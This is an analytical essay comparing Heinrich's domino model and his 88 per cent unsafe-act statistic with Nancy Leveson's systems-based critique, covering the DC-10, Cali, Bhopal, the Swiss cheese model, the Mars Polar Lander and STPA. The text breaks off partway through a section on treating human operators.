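# Nancy Leveson's critique of Heinrich's domino model and of blaming workers for accidents, applied to software and AI

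## Heinrich's dominoes and the claim that workers cause most accidents

Herbert William Heinrich (1886–1962) was an American insurance engineer who likened an industrial accident to a row of falling dominoes and attributed 88 per cent of accidents to workers' unsafe acts. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that describing accidents as chains of events leaves out their causes in complex, software-driven systems, and that blaming operators hides design faults. They disagree about whether prevention should start with the act just before the harm or with the design of the system in which the person acted.

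This reflects a disagreement about accident models, which are general accounts of how accidents happen. An accident model determines what investigators look for and what designers try to prevent. Heinrich's model is an event chain, in which each event leads directly to the next until a loss occurs. An investigator who thinks in event chains traces backwards from the loss, has to stop somewhere, and calls the event at that point the "root cause". Heinrich uses "hazard" to mean a physical danger, such as an unguarded machine, while Leveson uses it to mean a state of the system that can lead to a loss under some conditions, such as an aircraft being unable to slow down as it nears its parking stand.

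### The five dominoes

Heinrich had no university education. He worked his way up to marine engineer and then spent most of his career at the Travelers Insurance Company in Hartford, Connecticut. By 1929, when he published *Relation of Accident Statistics to Industrial Accident Prevention*, he was assistant superintendent of its engineering and inspection division. He argued in that paper that the purpose of accident statistics should determine their form, which is relevant to how his own figures are read. His book *Industrial Accident Prevention* followed in 1931 and went through three more editions in his lifetime.

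The domino model has five factors, which Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* lists in this order:

1. Ancestry and social environment: what a person inherits, and the surroundings that form him.
2. Fault of person: a resulting failing, such as bad temper, ignorance or carelessness.
3. Unsafe act, or mechanical or physical hazard: a worker does something dangerous, or a machine stands unguarded.
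4. Accident: someone falls, or a flying object hits someone.
5. Injury.

In the 1941 edition Heinrich wrote that "the fall of the first domino precipitates the fall of the entire row". Removing any one domino therefore keeps the last from falling, and he told engineers to remove the third, the unsafe act or hazard. An engineer can do little about a worker's ancestry or character, and once the accident is under way it is late to intervene. In a passage from that edition, reprinted by Hopkins (2023) in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Heinrich directs the engineer to the factors immediately before the accident and to the proximate reasons for them. His working rule, as quoted by Manuele (2011) in *Reviewing Heinrich*, was to stop the analysis at "the first proximate and most easily prevented cause".

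The third domino covers both unsafe acts and physical hazards, though, so removing it could mean correcting the worker or fitting a guard to the machine. The domino model gives no reason to prefer either, but Heinrich's percentages gave a reason to correct the worker. Leveson adds that his diagram traces even the physical hazards back to people's mistakes. His text supports her reading, since he wrote of a person with inherited or acquired faults who may or may not "permit a mechanical hazard to exist".

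Leveson dates the domino model to 1931. So does the International Labour Organization's reference work, the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), which in the same passage misreports the 10 per cent of unsafe conditions as "unsafe actions". The date is probably three years too early. Kym Bills puts the introduction of the domino metaphor in 1934, in an OHS Professional review (2021) of the fullest study of Heinrich. That study is by Carsten Busch, a safety professional who obtained many of Heinrich's papers from Travelers. The picture of the dominoes is on page 13 of the second edition of Heinrich's book, published in 1941. The 88 per cent figure does date from 1931. The later date for the dominoes doesn't weaken Leveson's argument, since she holds that Heinrich drew them to explain something he already believed about workers.

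### Where the 88 per cent came from

Heinrich drew on 75,000 cases. He took 12,000 at random from closed insurance claims, across many industries and regions, and 63,000 from what he called the records of plant owners. He put 88 per cent of the accidents down to unsafe acts, 10 per cent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and 2 per cent to causes nobody could have prevented. (The same book has a ratio of 300 no-injury accidents to 29 minor injuries and one major, which is a separate claim.)

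Heinrich did not allow a case to have more than one cause. Manuele, a safety consultant who compared all four editions of Heinrich's book, found this rule in the second, third and fourth. Heinrich wrote that he assigned major responsibility to a person or to a mechanical condition, "but in no case were both personal and mechanical causes charged".

That rule can produce almost any percentage. Take an invented set of 100 accidents. In 90 of them a worker did something unsafe and the equipment was also unsafe. In 4 there was only an unsafe act, in 4 only an unsafe condition, and in 2 neither. Someone who must pick one cause per accident has to settle the 90 mixed cases by judgement:

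| How the coder treats the 90 mixed accidents | Unsafe act | Unsafe condition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts both causes | 94 | 94 | 2 |
| Charges 84 to the worker, 6 to the condition | 88 | 10 | 2 |
| Charges 45 to each | 49 | 49 | 2 |
| Charges 6 to the worker, 84 to the condition | 10 | 88 | 2 |

The accidents are identical in every row. Heinrich's ratio comes out of them, and so does its mirror image.

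Real accidents may well involve both an unsafe act and a hazardous condition. Manuele cites a National Safety Council manual on 91,773 cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, where coders could record both kinds of cause. They found a hazardous condition behind 92 per cent of the nonfatal injuries and an unsafe act behind 93 per cent, so at least 85 per cent must have involved both. For 1960, both figures were above 98 per cent. The reporting form probably inflated these figures somewhat, since a clerk given two boxes will tend to fill both. But they still make it hard to treat Heinrich's split of 88 per cent unsafe acts and 10 per cent unsafe conditions as a fact about accidents. According to Manuele, Heinrich knew that other studies found acts and conditions about equally often, but he still assigned only one cause to each case.

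In one of Manuele's examples, a plant gave off a colourless, odourless toxic gas. Managers declined to replace a decaying alarm system and cut the maintenance staff by a third, and supervisors let people skip the gas test that the procedure required. The alarms failed, an employee went in without testing, and the gas killed him. An investigator who stops at the first proximate and most easily prevented cause would record only one unsafe act, the employee's failure to test for gas.

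Nobody can check how Heinrich made such choices. Dan Petersen, who revised the book for its fifth edition in 1980, said he and his co-author had only the earlier editions to work from. Busch has since recovered papers and some original notes, but his book still has a section on the missing data. Manuele also doubts that the files held enough information to settle the question, because insurance claim forms rarely had a place for causes. About 80 per cent of the more than 1,700 investigation reports he has read gave inadequate information about causes. Judith Erickson, a safety consultant, told Safety+Health that some of the supervisors whose reports Heinrich relied on "had a stake in blaming the employee". James Howe, formerly of the United Auto Workers, thinks Heinrich was probably "accurately reporting bad data".

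These objections invalidate 88:10:2 as a measurement, but they do not supply a better number, and Manuele's argument is weaker when he offers one. He endorses a rule from the quality-control theorist W. Edwards Deming that 85 per cent of problems lie in the system and 15 per cent with the worker. He says his reading of the 1,700 reports led him to a comparable conclusion, although he calls those same reports an unsound basis for conclusions about causes. The 85:15 split has the same defect as Heinrich's, because somebody had to decide whether to blame the system or the worker.

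### The case for Heinrich

Critics who quote the 88 per cent seldom mention that the longest chapter of the 1941 edition, at nearly 100 pages, is about guarding machinery. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a blog post that goes through that edition page by page, reports that Heinrich thought preventive measures on machines work better than measures on people, even though machines make no mistakes of their own. He wanted engineers to attack the source of danger first. He wrote of human and technical causes that "both kinds of causes should be eliminated as far as possible", and he expected the greatest gain in safety at the design stage, a view close to Leveson's. In his eighth axiom, he argued that management has the best opportunity to prevent accidents and is therefore responsible for preventing them.

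Heinrich also did not believe that the dominoes always fall. "Many things may occur to break the chain", he wrote. He noted that a person with faults may not act unsafely, an unsafe act may cause no accident, and a person may fall without being hurt. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist of industrial disasters, calls this a massive contradiction of the domino picture and concludes that the picture never mattered much to Heinrich. Hopkins considers it a "thought bubble", an introductory metaphor that Heinrich used only once more.

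Hopkins goes a little too far. He was defending another theorist, James Reason, whose Swiss cheese model Leveson had called a reinvention of the dominoes, and his case is stronger if the dominoes were a minor image that she revived. The image may have been marginal, but the idea behind it was the first of Heinrich's ten axioms, which states that an injury "invariably results from a completed sequence of factors". Heinrich's admission does show that he saw the sequence as a list of things that must all be present for an injury, any of which might fail to lead to the next, and this is more sensible than the image of a toppling row suggests.

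Busch has done the most to place Heinrich in his historical context. Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a thesis at Lund University, found that recent safety writers attribute claims to Heinrich that his work does not support. Busch (2021), in *Preventing Industrial Accidents*, adds that few of the people who argue about Heinrich have read him, since his book has been out of print for decades. In an interview with Safety Labs by Slice, *Revisiting Heinrich's Impact on Safety*, Busch says Heinrich stressed direct causes because of his audience. Heinrich was writing for managers, especially top managers, to whom safety was a new burden, so he gave them short lists and ratios they could remember. This fits his 1929 argument that statistics should suit their purpose. It also implies that the figures were a teaching aid, and Busch accepts that the insurance data behind them were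 biased.

His own reading of 88:10:2, which OHS Professional quotes, is that "almost every accident has a human component". That is probably true, but Heinrich claimed more when he attributed each accident to either the human or the physical side. The milder claim gives no reason to start with the worker, since 94 of the 100 accidents in the invented set above have a human component and 94 have a physical one.

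### Did he turn attention from design to workers?

Leveson argues that Heinrich, convinced that people cause most accidents, persuaded industry of this so successfully that he drew attention away from design. The evidence from his own writing is mixed. He wrote a chapter on machine guards, but also passages such as the one Manuele quotes, which calls "man failure" the heart of the problem and says that "methods of control must be directed toward man failure". He made employers responsible for prevention but limited the practical use of psychology to employees. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* expresses dismay that he asked for safety rules to be enforced whatever the reason for breaking them, and that he played down underlying causes he had identified a few dozen pages earlier. Busch told Safety Labs by Slice that during the Second World War Heinrich came close to equating an accident with sabotage.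 In another paper, Heinrich called people the "root remedy".

Not everyone thought this way at the time. Busch points to Crystal Eastman, who studied work accidents in Pittsburgh and in 1910, two decades before Heinrich's book, used statistics to refute the idea that worker carelessness was to blame. Her work also counts against Leveson's charge, because it shows that people already held this belief before Heinrich gave it a number and made it look scientific.

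People then repeated the number without the chapter on guards. *Occupational Safety and Workmens Compensation*, a compendium chapter apparently written in the early 1970s, reports that the 1931 figures helped behavioural theories gain influence and that industrial safety shifted its emphasis to carelessness, boredom and fatigue. Behaviour-based safety, an approach in which firms identify unsafe behaviour by workers and try to change it, came later. Thomas Krause, one of its leading figures, wrote in 1990 that behaviour causes perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of incidents. By 2005 he had changed his mind and called the division into behavioural and equipment causes "not useful" and possibly harmful. Insurers also found the figure useful. Bruce Main, who runs a design-safety firm, told Safety+Health of a broker who assured managers, as part of a sales pitch, that unsafe acts cause 85 to 95 per cent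 of accidents. Manuele thinks the appeal is that retraining a worker or reposting a procedure is easier than changing the system of work.

Most of this evidence is testimony, much of it from people who want Heinrich's ideas abandoned, and it cannot establish how much machine design suffered. There is clearer evidence of his standing with practitioners. ASSP Penn-Jersey's *Do You or Your Acquaintances Suffer from Scotosis?* reports that when the National Safety Council polled readers online in August 2011, 29 per cent called his theories completely true, 57 per cent somewhat valid, and 5 per cent absolutely false. Respondents chose whether to take part, so these percentages are rough.

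On the evidence, Leveson is right that the 88 per cent figure led people to blame workers, but she is less fair to Heinrich himself, who told his readers to guard the machine. Her complaint about design best fits his method of counting. Main describes a worker who has to defeat an interlock, the device that keeps a machine from running while someone is inside it, because there is no other way to clear a jam. Heinrich's rule counts this as an unsafe act, and the statistics leave out the designer who made it part of the job.

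## Leveson's objections to event chains and to blaming operators

Leveson (2011) argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that event chains tend to leave designers out of both individual investigations and accident statistics.

Leveson grants that an event chain works well for some accidents. For example, moisture gets into a pressurised metal tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and fragments hit the people nearby. An engineer can break this chain by coating the metal, lowering the pressure as the tank ages or putting a mesh screen around it. But if managers under financial pressure keep an ageing tank at full pressure, even this chain has no obvious place for the reason behind their decision.

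### Where the chain stops

An investigator who traces backwards from a loss can always go back one more step. Leveson lists the usual reasons for stopping: the event is of a familiar kind, it broke a rule, it is the first thing anyone could correct, there is no more information, or going further would embarrass the organisation. She takes another reason from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who observed that it is hard to trace a chain back "through" a person. An engineer can look for the physical cause of corrosion, but a worker may have pulled the wrong lever because of the panel's layout, which is not an event that can be added to the chain.

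Her main case is the DC-10 airliner. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the passenger floor gave way, and the aircraft lost the control cables that ran through it. The pilot, Bryce McCormick, had worried about this kind of accident and taught himself to fly the aircraft using only its engines, and he landed safely. It then emerged that the door could look closed from outside when it was not, and that the cockpit warning could fail. Federal investigators and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended design changes. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix to stop handlers from forcing it. In March 1974 the cargo door opened on a full Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed and severed the cables, and 346 people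 died. McDonnell Douglas blamed the ground crew again, but this time the Federal Aviation Administration ordered modifications to every DC-10.

This shows how much harm a badly chosen stopping point can do. It is weaker evidence against event chains themselves, because the investigators who wanted a new design worked from the same sequence of events. McDonnell Douglas also had an obvious interest in ending the chain at the handler. Leveson argues that the event chain included no rule for tracing causes back past him.

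In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson writes that when the purpose of an inquiry is to find someone to blame, it often ends once a suitable person is found. In most of the reports she had reviewed on recent aerospace accidents involving software, the investigators stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators, and did not examine why the operators had made their errors.

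Still, every inquiry has to stop somewhere. Hopkins points out that any accident has infinitely many causes without which it would not have happened, including the injured worker's decision to come in that day. He recommends looking for causes that somebody can control. This is sensible, but it would not have settled the argument after Windsor, since the manufacturer could control the door and the handler's employer could control the handler. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, now holds that there is "no such thing as a root cause". Investigators who give up the label are no longer tempted to stop at one event, but they must still decide how far to look.

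### What joins one event to the next

Even when everyone agrees on the events, they may disagree about what connects them. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. A pilot had asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach, named after a radio beacon, and a pilot then typed R into the flight management system, the computer that was helping them navigate. The correct entry was ROZO. R stood for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson gives seven explanations of the wrong entry, and each suggests a different person or body that could have prevented it:

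| Explanation | Who could have acted |
|---|---|
| The pilot changed course without checking the effect on the flight path | The pilot |
| The captain entered the waypoint without the usual check by the other pilot | The crew |
| The chart identified Rozo as R, but the computer used a different identifier | The suppliers of charts and data |
| The computer did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not the closest | The computer's designers |
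| The airline had not warned pilots about duplicate identifiers or trained them well enough on the computer's logic | The airline |
| Jeppesen-Sanderson, which supplied both charts and navigation data, had not told airlines how the two differed | Jeppesen-Sanderson |
| No single worldwide standard covered electronic navigation databases | International standards bodies |

In the 2004 paper Leveson says that each of these fully explains the sequence. That is an overstatement, and her argument is stronger without it. The lack of a standard helps explain why chart and computer disagreed, the disagreement helps explain why R looked right, and the missing check helps explain why nobody caught the mistake. These explanations are compatible, so an investigator has to choose between them only under a rule like Heinrich's, which allows one cause per accident.

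The Colombian investigators named four causes, all failings of the crew. One was that the crew had not gone back to basic radio navigation when computer-assisted navigation "became confusing and demanded an excessive workload". Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, asks why the cause was the crew's confusion and not the confusing automation. The investigators listed the mismatched names only as a "contributory factor". A US jury later held the airline 75 per cent responsible, Jeppesen 17 per cent and Honeywell, which made parts of the automated system, 8 per cent. Leveson considers these percentages arbitrary and no help in preventing another crash, but she credits the jury with rejecting an oversimplified idea of cause.

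Such labels can affect what people do next. After earlier incidents with the Airbus A300, a service bulletin described a modification to its flight control computers. According to Leveson, the bulletin only recommended the change because nobody had labelled the computer problem a "cause" of those incidents. China Airlines decided to wait until the computers next needed repair. In April 1994 one of its A300s crashed on the approach to Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people.

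### Slow causes and their effect on risk estimates

Leveson thinks the most serious fault of event chains is that they leave out conditions that build up over years. Her example is Bhopal, India, where in December 1984 a Union Carbide plant released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical that reacts violently with water. In her 2011 book she gives a conservative estimate of 2,000 deaths, and in 2020 she speaks of tens of thousands. As an event chain, the accident begins with a worker washing out pipes. He closed the valves, but nobody inserted the safety disc meant to back them up if they leaked. Water reached a storage tank, the contents reacted, a relief valve opened, and the wind carried the gas into the city.

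The Indian government and Union Carbide both blamed the worker, although the company's lawyers argued that the cause was sabotage. The maintenance department was responsible for inserting the disc, but its worksheet did not mention the disc. A second-shift supervisor should have overseen the washing, but the company had abolished the post to save money.

Demand for the chemical had fallen sharply after 1981, and Union Carbide was pressing its Indian managers to cut losses. The managers halved the maintenance and operating staff. They turned off the refrigeration unit, so the chemical sat at nearly 20 °C when the manual allowed no more than 5 °C. To match, they raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11 °C to 20 °C. The scrubber that should have neutralised escaping gas and the flare tower that should have burned it were both out of service for lack of maintenance. An audit two years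 earlier had found many of the plant's faults, but nobody made sure that managers corrected them.

Leveson concludes that if someone had inserted the disc that day, something else would have set off an accident. Nobody can test this, though a similar leak the year before makes it plausible. Cost-cutting was only part of the trouble, because the safety equipment also had design faults. The water curtain reached 40 to 50 feet, while the gas came out at 108 feet, and the scrubber and flare tower were too small for a release of this size even when they worked.

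Her claim that an event chain cannot include such causes is too strong. Turning off a refrigeration unit is an event, and Leveson conceded in 2020 that management decisions could go into the chain. It is much harder to show in a chain that one decision weakened several protections at once, and leaving this out can badly distort an estimate of risk.

In its simplest form, probabilistic risk assessment multiplies the probabilities of the events in a chain. Suppose a plant has five protections, each out of service one-tenth of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five are out at once is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they are out only when a single decision to save money disables all five, the chance is one in ten.

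| Why protections are out of service | Any one is out | All five are out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, unrelated reasons | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One shared decision accounts for a tenth of each protection's outages | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 100 |
| One shared decision accounts for every outage | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |

An inspector who recorded separately how often each protection was out of service would get the same figure in every row. But even the small shared cause in the middle row makes the disaster about a thousand times more likely than the inspector would calculate by multiplying those figures.

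Risk analysts have methods for including shared causes, and the middle row is a simple version of one. These methods work only if somebody thinks of the shared cause and can estimate its probability. Leveson doubts that anyone can do this for management decisions or design errors. She describes an Air Force system with two relief valves. An operator was supposed to open the second if the first did not open. In a risk assessment, analysts correctly concluded that both valves were unlikely to fail together. But the indicator lights showed only that power had reached the first valve, not whether it had opened. One day the first valve stayed shut but the lights came on, so the operator left the second valve closed, and the system exploded. The analysts had not considered a wiring error, and if they had known about it, they would have fixed it instead of estimating its probability.

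This is a good reason to distrust a very small risk estimate that assumes independence, but it does not make risk assessment worthless. Leveson's recent wording is also milder. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) says that the older tools rest on assumptions about causes that are "no longer complete".

### Why operators get the blame

In the nineteenth century, American railway workers had to step between two cars to couple them. By Leveson's figures, coupling accidents killed 16,000 workers and crippled 170,000 between 1888 and 1894. These totals look high for coupling alone and may include other railway accidents. Managers blamed carelessness and said they could do nothing except tell workers to take more care. Automatic couplers had been shown to work some twenty years before, but fitting them was expensive. Congress required them in 1893, and by June 1896 the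 death rate had dropped by 35 per cent, according to *Scientific American*.

An economic depression also began in 1893 and reduced railway traffic, so the coupler may not be the only reason for the improvement. The case is still a good answer to the managers' argument, because a coupler that kept workers from standing between the cars would have saved many of those who died, even if all of them had been careless.

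Leveson gives several reasons to distrust statistics that blame operators, such as the claim, still made, that pilots cause 70 to 80 per cent of aircraft accidents. The less investigators know about an accident, the more likely they are to blame the operator, and thorough investigations of serious accidents almost always find other factors. She cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who drew on a US Air Force study to argue that "human error" is a convenient label when the real cause is uncertain, complex or embarrassing. Hindsight makes the right decision look more obvious than it was. Investigators can also nearly always find a broken rule, because operators routinely adapt written procedures to get the work done, even in nuclear power plants. Following the rules doesn't guarantee safety either. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of the operators' major mistakes was to follow the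 procedures they had.

Accident statistics also leave out the accidents that operators prevent, such as the one McCormick averted at Windsor. Suppose equipment faults endanger 1,000 flights, crews save 950 of them, and investigators find crew error in 40 of the 50 crashes. The published statistics will show crew error in 80 per cent of crashes, although crews saved 95 per cent of the endangered flights.

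These arguments show that the usual figures probably exaggerate the operator's role in accidents, but they don't show by how much, and Leveson offers no corrected figure. They also don't show that operators seldom make mistakes, since at Cali a pilot did type the wrong thing. Leveson claims that people's surroundings shape what they do, so changing those surroundings will reduce errors more than rewards and punishments will. The coupler example supports this, but she states the principle more firmly than one case justifies.

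Leveson cites a case from the US Air Force in which there was no operator to blame. From 1952 to 1966 the Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft and 8,547 people in accidents, most of which it attributed to pilots. Some aerospace engineers argued in the 1950s that safety had to be designed into an aircraft, as performance was, but the Air Force did not take them seriously. Then it began to develop intercontinental ballistic missiles, which ran on liquid fuel and often exploded. No pilot was on board, so the Air Force had to look for other causes, and it set up programmes in what engineers came to call system safety. This suggests that blaming pilots had let the Air Force put off questions about design, though it does not show that the pilots were blameless. Leveson attributes the same effect to Heinrich's figures in industry.

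### Is the Swiss cheese model a row of dominoes?

The English psychologist James Reason, who died in February 2025 according to Flight Safety Australia, is best known for the Swiss cheese model. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of cheese with holes. Some holes are unsafe acts by pilots, nurses or plant operators. Others are "latent conditions", such as poor maintenance or a bad management decision, which may lie dormant for years. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

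In her 2020 text, Leveson says that the Swiss cheese model and the domino model are the same model drawn differently, in which each event is "necessary and sufficient" for the next. She considers the Swiss cheese model less general than an ordinary event chain because it concentrates on human error.

Hopkins replies that she has confused two kinds of cause. A falling domino is sufficient to knock over the next one, but a hole in one slice does not make a hole in the next. If the first barrier fails, the second will normally stop the accident. Each failure is necessary, since any barrier that held would have prevented the accident, but none is sufficient by itself.

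He is right, and Leveson's own text supports him. A few pages earlier, she takes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill the idea that a cause is a set of conditions that are sufficient together. Fire, for example, needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and none of them is enough alone. Holes that line up through every slice in the Swiss cheese drawing are a set of conditions of this kind, so the drawing does represent a combination of failures, although Leveson writes that it is unclear whether it can.

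The distinction separates Reason from the domino picture more than from Heinrich himself, who knew that one factor might not lead to the next. The bigger difference is that Heinrich traced unsafe acts to ancestry and personal faults, while Reason traced them to the organisation. Reason also allowed for accidents without any unsafe act by front-line staff. Hopkins's examples are the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, which he attributes to decisions managers made before launch.

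Larouzee and Le Coze (2020) support Hopkins on this in *Good and bad reasons*, a history of Reason's models. The 1990 version already included senior decision-makers and line managers among its layers. A 1993 version added a path from management decisions straight to the defences, without an unsafe act in between. As far as they know, critics have addressed only the simplified drawing that Reason published in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000. Leveson's complaints that Reason makes an unsafe act the final event and ignores underlying causes therefore do not apply to his theory.

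These objections apply more strongly to the drawing of Reason's model that most people know. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 survey in which Perneger showed the drawing, without any text, to health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Few understood that the holes stood for both latent conditions and unsafe acts, and about half thought the arrow through the holes led to an error rather than to the risk of an accident. The survey shows that much of Reason's theory is lost when the drawing appears alone, though it does not show that the drawing leads people to blame operators.

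By 1997 Reason had also come to worry that the search for causes remote from the accident might have gone too far, and other researchers later warned of a "witch-hunt" for guilty managers. Leveson's argument about blame should apply to managers as well, since they too work under pressures they did not create.

Her objection about independence still holds. Reason wrote in 1990 that the chance of a path through all the defences at any one time was "very small indeed". At Bhopal it was not small, because the same cuts had weakened several defences. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, but says that this "is not the fault of the model". He adds that asking why barriers were missing leads to organisational causes, possibly only a few, which is close to what Leveson says about Bhopal. Reason's fuller versions have room for such a shared cause, but someone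 who sees only the familiar row of separate slices has no reason to look for one.

The Swiss cheese model also represents gradual decline poorly. Safeguard's *pure reason*, a sympathetic retrospective, calls it a "static metaphor" that could not capture the slow erosion of safety, although Reason once drew a mouse nibbling at one of the slices. The model explains accidents by failed defences, so it is a poor guide to accidents in which every part works as its designers specified.

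## Software accidents in which no part fails, and Leveson's alternative

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, an uncrewed spacecraft, during its descent to Mars in December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor, and the software was designed to switch off the descent engines when the sensors signalled touchdown. The sensors could give a false signal when the legs unfolded in the air. According to Leveson's 2011 book, the software registered this signal as a landing and switched off the engines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, this probably happened about 130 feet (40 metres) up, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour.

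Neither the legs nor the software had failed. The false signal was normal for sensors of this kind, and the programmers had followed their instructions to treat such a signal as a landing. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in which every part meets its specification and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) records that the spacecraft sent no telemetry during its descent. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board found "compelling evidence" of an early shutdown but could not rule out other causes, such as a damaged heat shield. The flaw that could cause an early shutdown was real whether or not it destroyed the spacecraft, and engineers corrected it on the next lander.

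### Why software strains an event chain

The mistake behind this accident was an omission from the software's requirements, the document that tells programmers what a program must do. The accident is easy to write as an event chain: the legs unfold, the sensors send a signal, the software switches off the engines, and the lander falls. That chain leaves out the mistake because an omission is not an event. An investigator could add "managers approved the requirements" afterwards, much as one could add the cost-cutting at Bhopal. But before the accident, an analyst who looked only for parts that might break would have found nothing wrong.

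Leveson describes software as the design of a machine without the physical machine. A general-purpose computer becomes an autopilot when someone loads the right instructions. An autopilot expert decides how it should behave and explains this to a software engineer, who usually knows much less about autopilots. She thinks this extra step causes the most serious software problems.

Engineers usually protect against worn parts by adding duplicates, but software doesn't wear out, and a duplicate does little to protect against a bad requirement. A second computer running the same program would have switched off the lander's engines too. Materials also limit how complicated a mechanical device can be, whereas programmers can easily write software whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility". In one of her examples, an F-18 fighter crashed after getting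 into a position that its software wasn't programmed to handle, because its engineers had assumed the position was impossible.

### Reliability and safety

Engineers define reliability as the probability that something will meet its specified requirements for a given time under given conditions. Leveson defines safety as the absence of accidents. A chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule while leaking poison is reliable but unsafe. An operator who prevents an accident by ignoring a bad procedure is safe but unreliable in following procedures.

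Reliability and safety can conflict. Strengthening a pressurised tank makes it burst less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage may be worse. Safety requirements can also conflict with each other. Train doors must stay shut unless the train is at a platform, but in an emergency they must open anywhere.

Chahal and Mohammed (2019), in *Assessment of Hazard Analysis and Implementation of STPA in Process Industry*, describe such a conflict at a terminal that loads liquefied natural gas onto ships. An emergency signal from a ship closed the loading valves within five seconds. A protective system then opened a valve into a drum to relieve the resulting pressure surge. The drum filled almost at once, so a second protective system, designed to prevent overfilling, closed the valves leading to the drum and cut off the pressure relief. Both systems worked as designed,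 and making either more reliable would only have made the conflict more likely.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined 387 errors that engineers had found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classed 209 of them as safety-related, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each of these, she looked for the fault in the program, then the human mistake behind it, then the weakness in the development process that had made the mistake likely.

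In about half of the safety-related errors, the software performed a function incorrectly. Lutz traced such errors mainly to people who had misunderstood the requirements or never received them, rather than to bad coding. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half the safety-related errors of this kind. When the software did not fit the rest of the spacecraft, the usual reason was poor communication between teams, often between programmers and systems engineers.

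These errors had survived until late in testing, when programmers had probably already removed many simple coding mistakes, so the sample may overstate the share of requirements errors. Leveson goes much further than Lutz's data when she says that nearly all serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, and that making software more reliable will have little effect on safety. Even if the first claim is true, the second doesn't follow, since coding errors may cause few accidents because engineers work hard to remove them.

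Expecting complete requirements at the start is also unrealistic. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers continue to discover requirements for spacecraft and similar systems after those systems are in use.

### STAMP: accidents as a loss of control

Leveson's alternative to the event chain is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint, a limit on what the system may do, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A broken valve can cause a violation, but so can a bad requirement or a management decision. In her 2026 article, Leveson says STAMP extends the older assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them.

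A control structure enforces the constraints. It has levels of controllers, each sending commands to the level below and receiving feedback from it. Software may control an engine, while a pilot supervises the software, an airline directs the pilot, and a regulator oversees the airline. A problem at one level may need a solution at another. For example, a pilot who sees danger on the runway is right to abort the landing, but Leveson reports that at a busy airport this has led to near misses with aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot can't see enough of the traffic to prevent this, so someone has to change the airport's procedures or its layout.

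Each controller also has a process model, a representation of the current state of the thing it controls. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it may be just a few stored values. The model may be wrong from the start, because of poor training or a programming error, or become wrong when feedback is false, missing or late. The Mars Polar Lander's software recorded that the spacecraft had landed while it was still in the air.

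After any accident, one can say that some constraint was not enforced. This makes STAMP hard to refute as a theory of accidents, and its value depends on whether it helps people find hazards before accidents happen. Leveson and her colleagues built STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) on STAMP for this purpose.

### The Mars Polar Lander in four steps

Analysts using STPA begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the lander, the loss is the destruction of the spacecraft. One hazard is that the lander is above the surface without enough thrust to land softly. Another is that its engines keep firing after it lands, which could tip it over.

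They then draw the control structure. The relevant part is a single loop in which the software commands the engines and receives feedback from the leg sensors and the instruments that measure height. The software's process model includes whether the lander has touched down.

The next step is to test each command against four ways in which it could be unsafe. The results for "shut down the engines" might look like this:

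| How the command could be unsafe | What would happen |
|---|---|
| The software gives it when it should not | The engines stop during the descent and the lander falls |
| The software withholds it when it is needed | The engines keep firing on the ground and may tip the lander over |
| The software gives it too early or too late | The lander drops the last few metres, or the engines fire too long after touchdown |
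| The software stops giving it too soon | The fuel valves do not close fully and the engines keep firing |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that would produce each unsafe control action. The software would shut down the engines during the descent if its process model showed that the lander had touched down. A broken leg sensor could cause this, and an older method would probably find that scenario. But working sensors could also give a false touchdown signal because of noise when the legs unfold. The missing safety constraint is that the software must ignore the leg sensors while the lander is more than 40 metres above the surface.

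The software has to disregard the false signal. A rule that only forbade shutting down the engines above 40 metres would not have been enough, because software that had stored the signal could act on it as soon as the lander reached that height.

This example benefits from hindsight. In 1999 the analysts would also have needed someone on the team who knew that unfolding the legs could trigger the sensors. STPA gives the team a reason to ask for that knowledge but doesn't supply it.

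### How the method treats a human operator

Analysts treat an operator's actions the same way as commands from software. They try to find out what state the operator thought the system was in and why the action seemed right. Leveson illustrates this with a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. While restarting a reactor after maintenance, the operators heated it when it was already too hot and did not respond to alarms.

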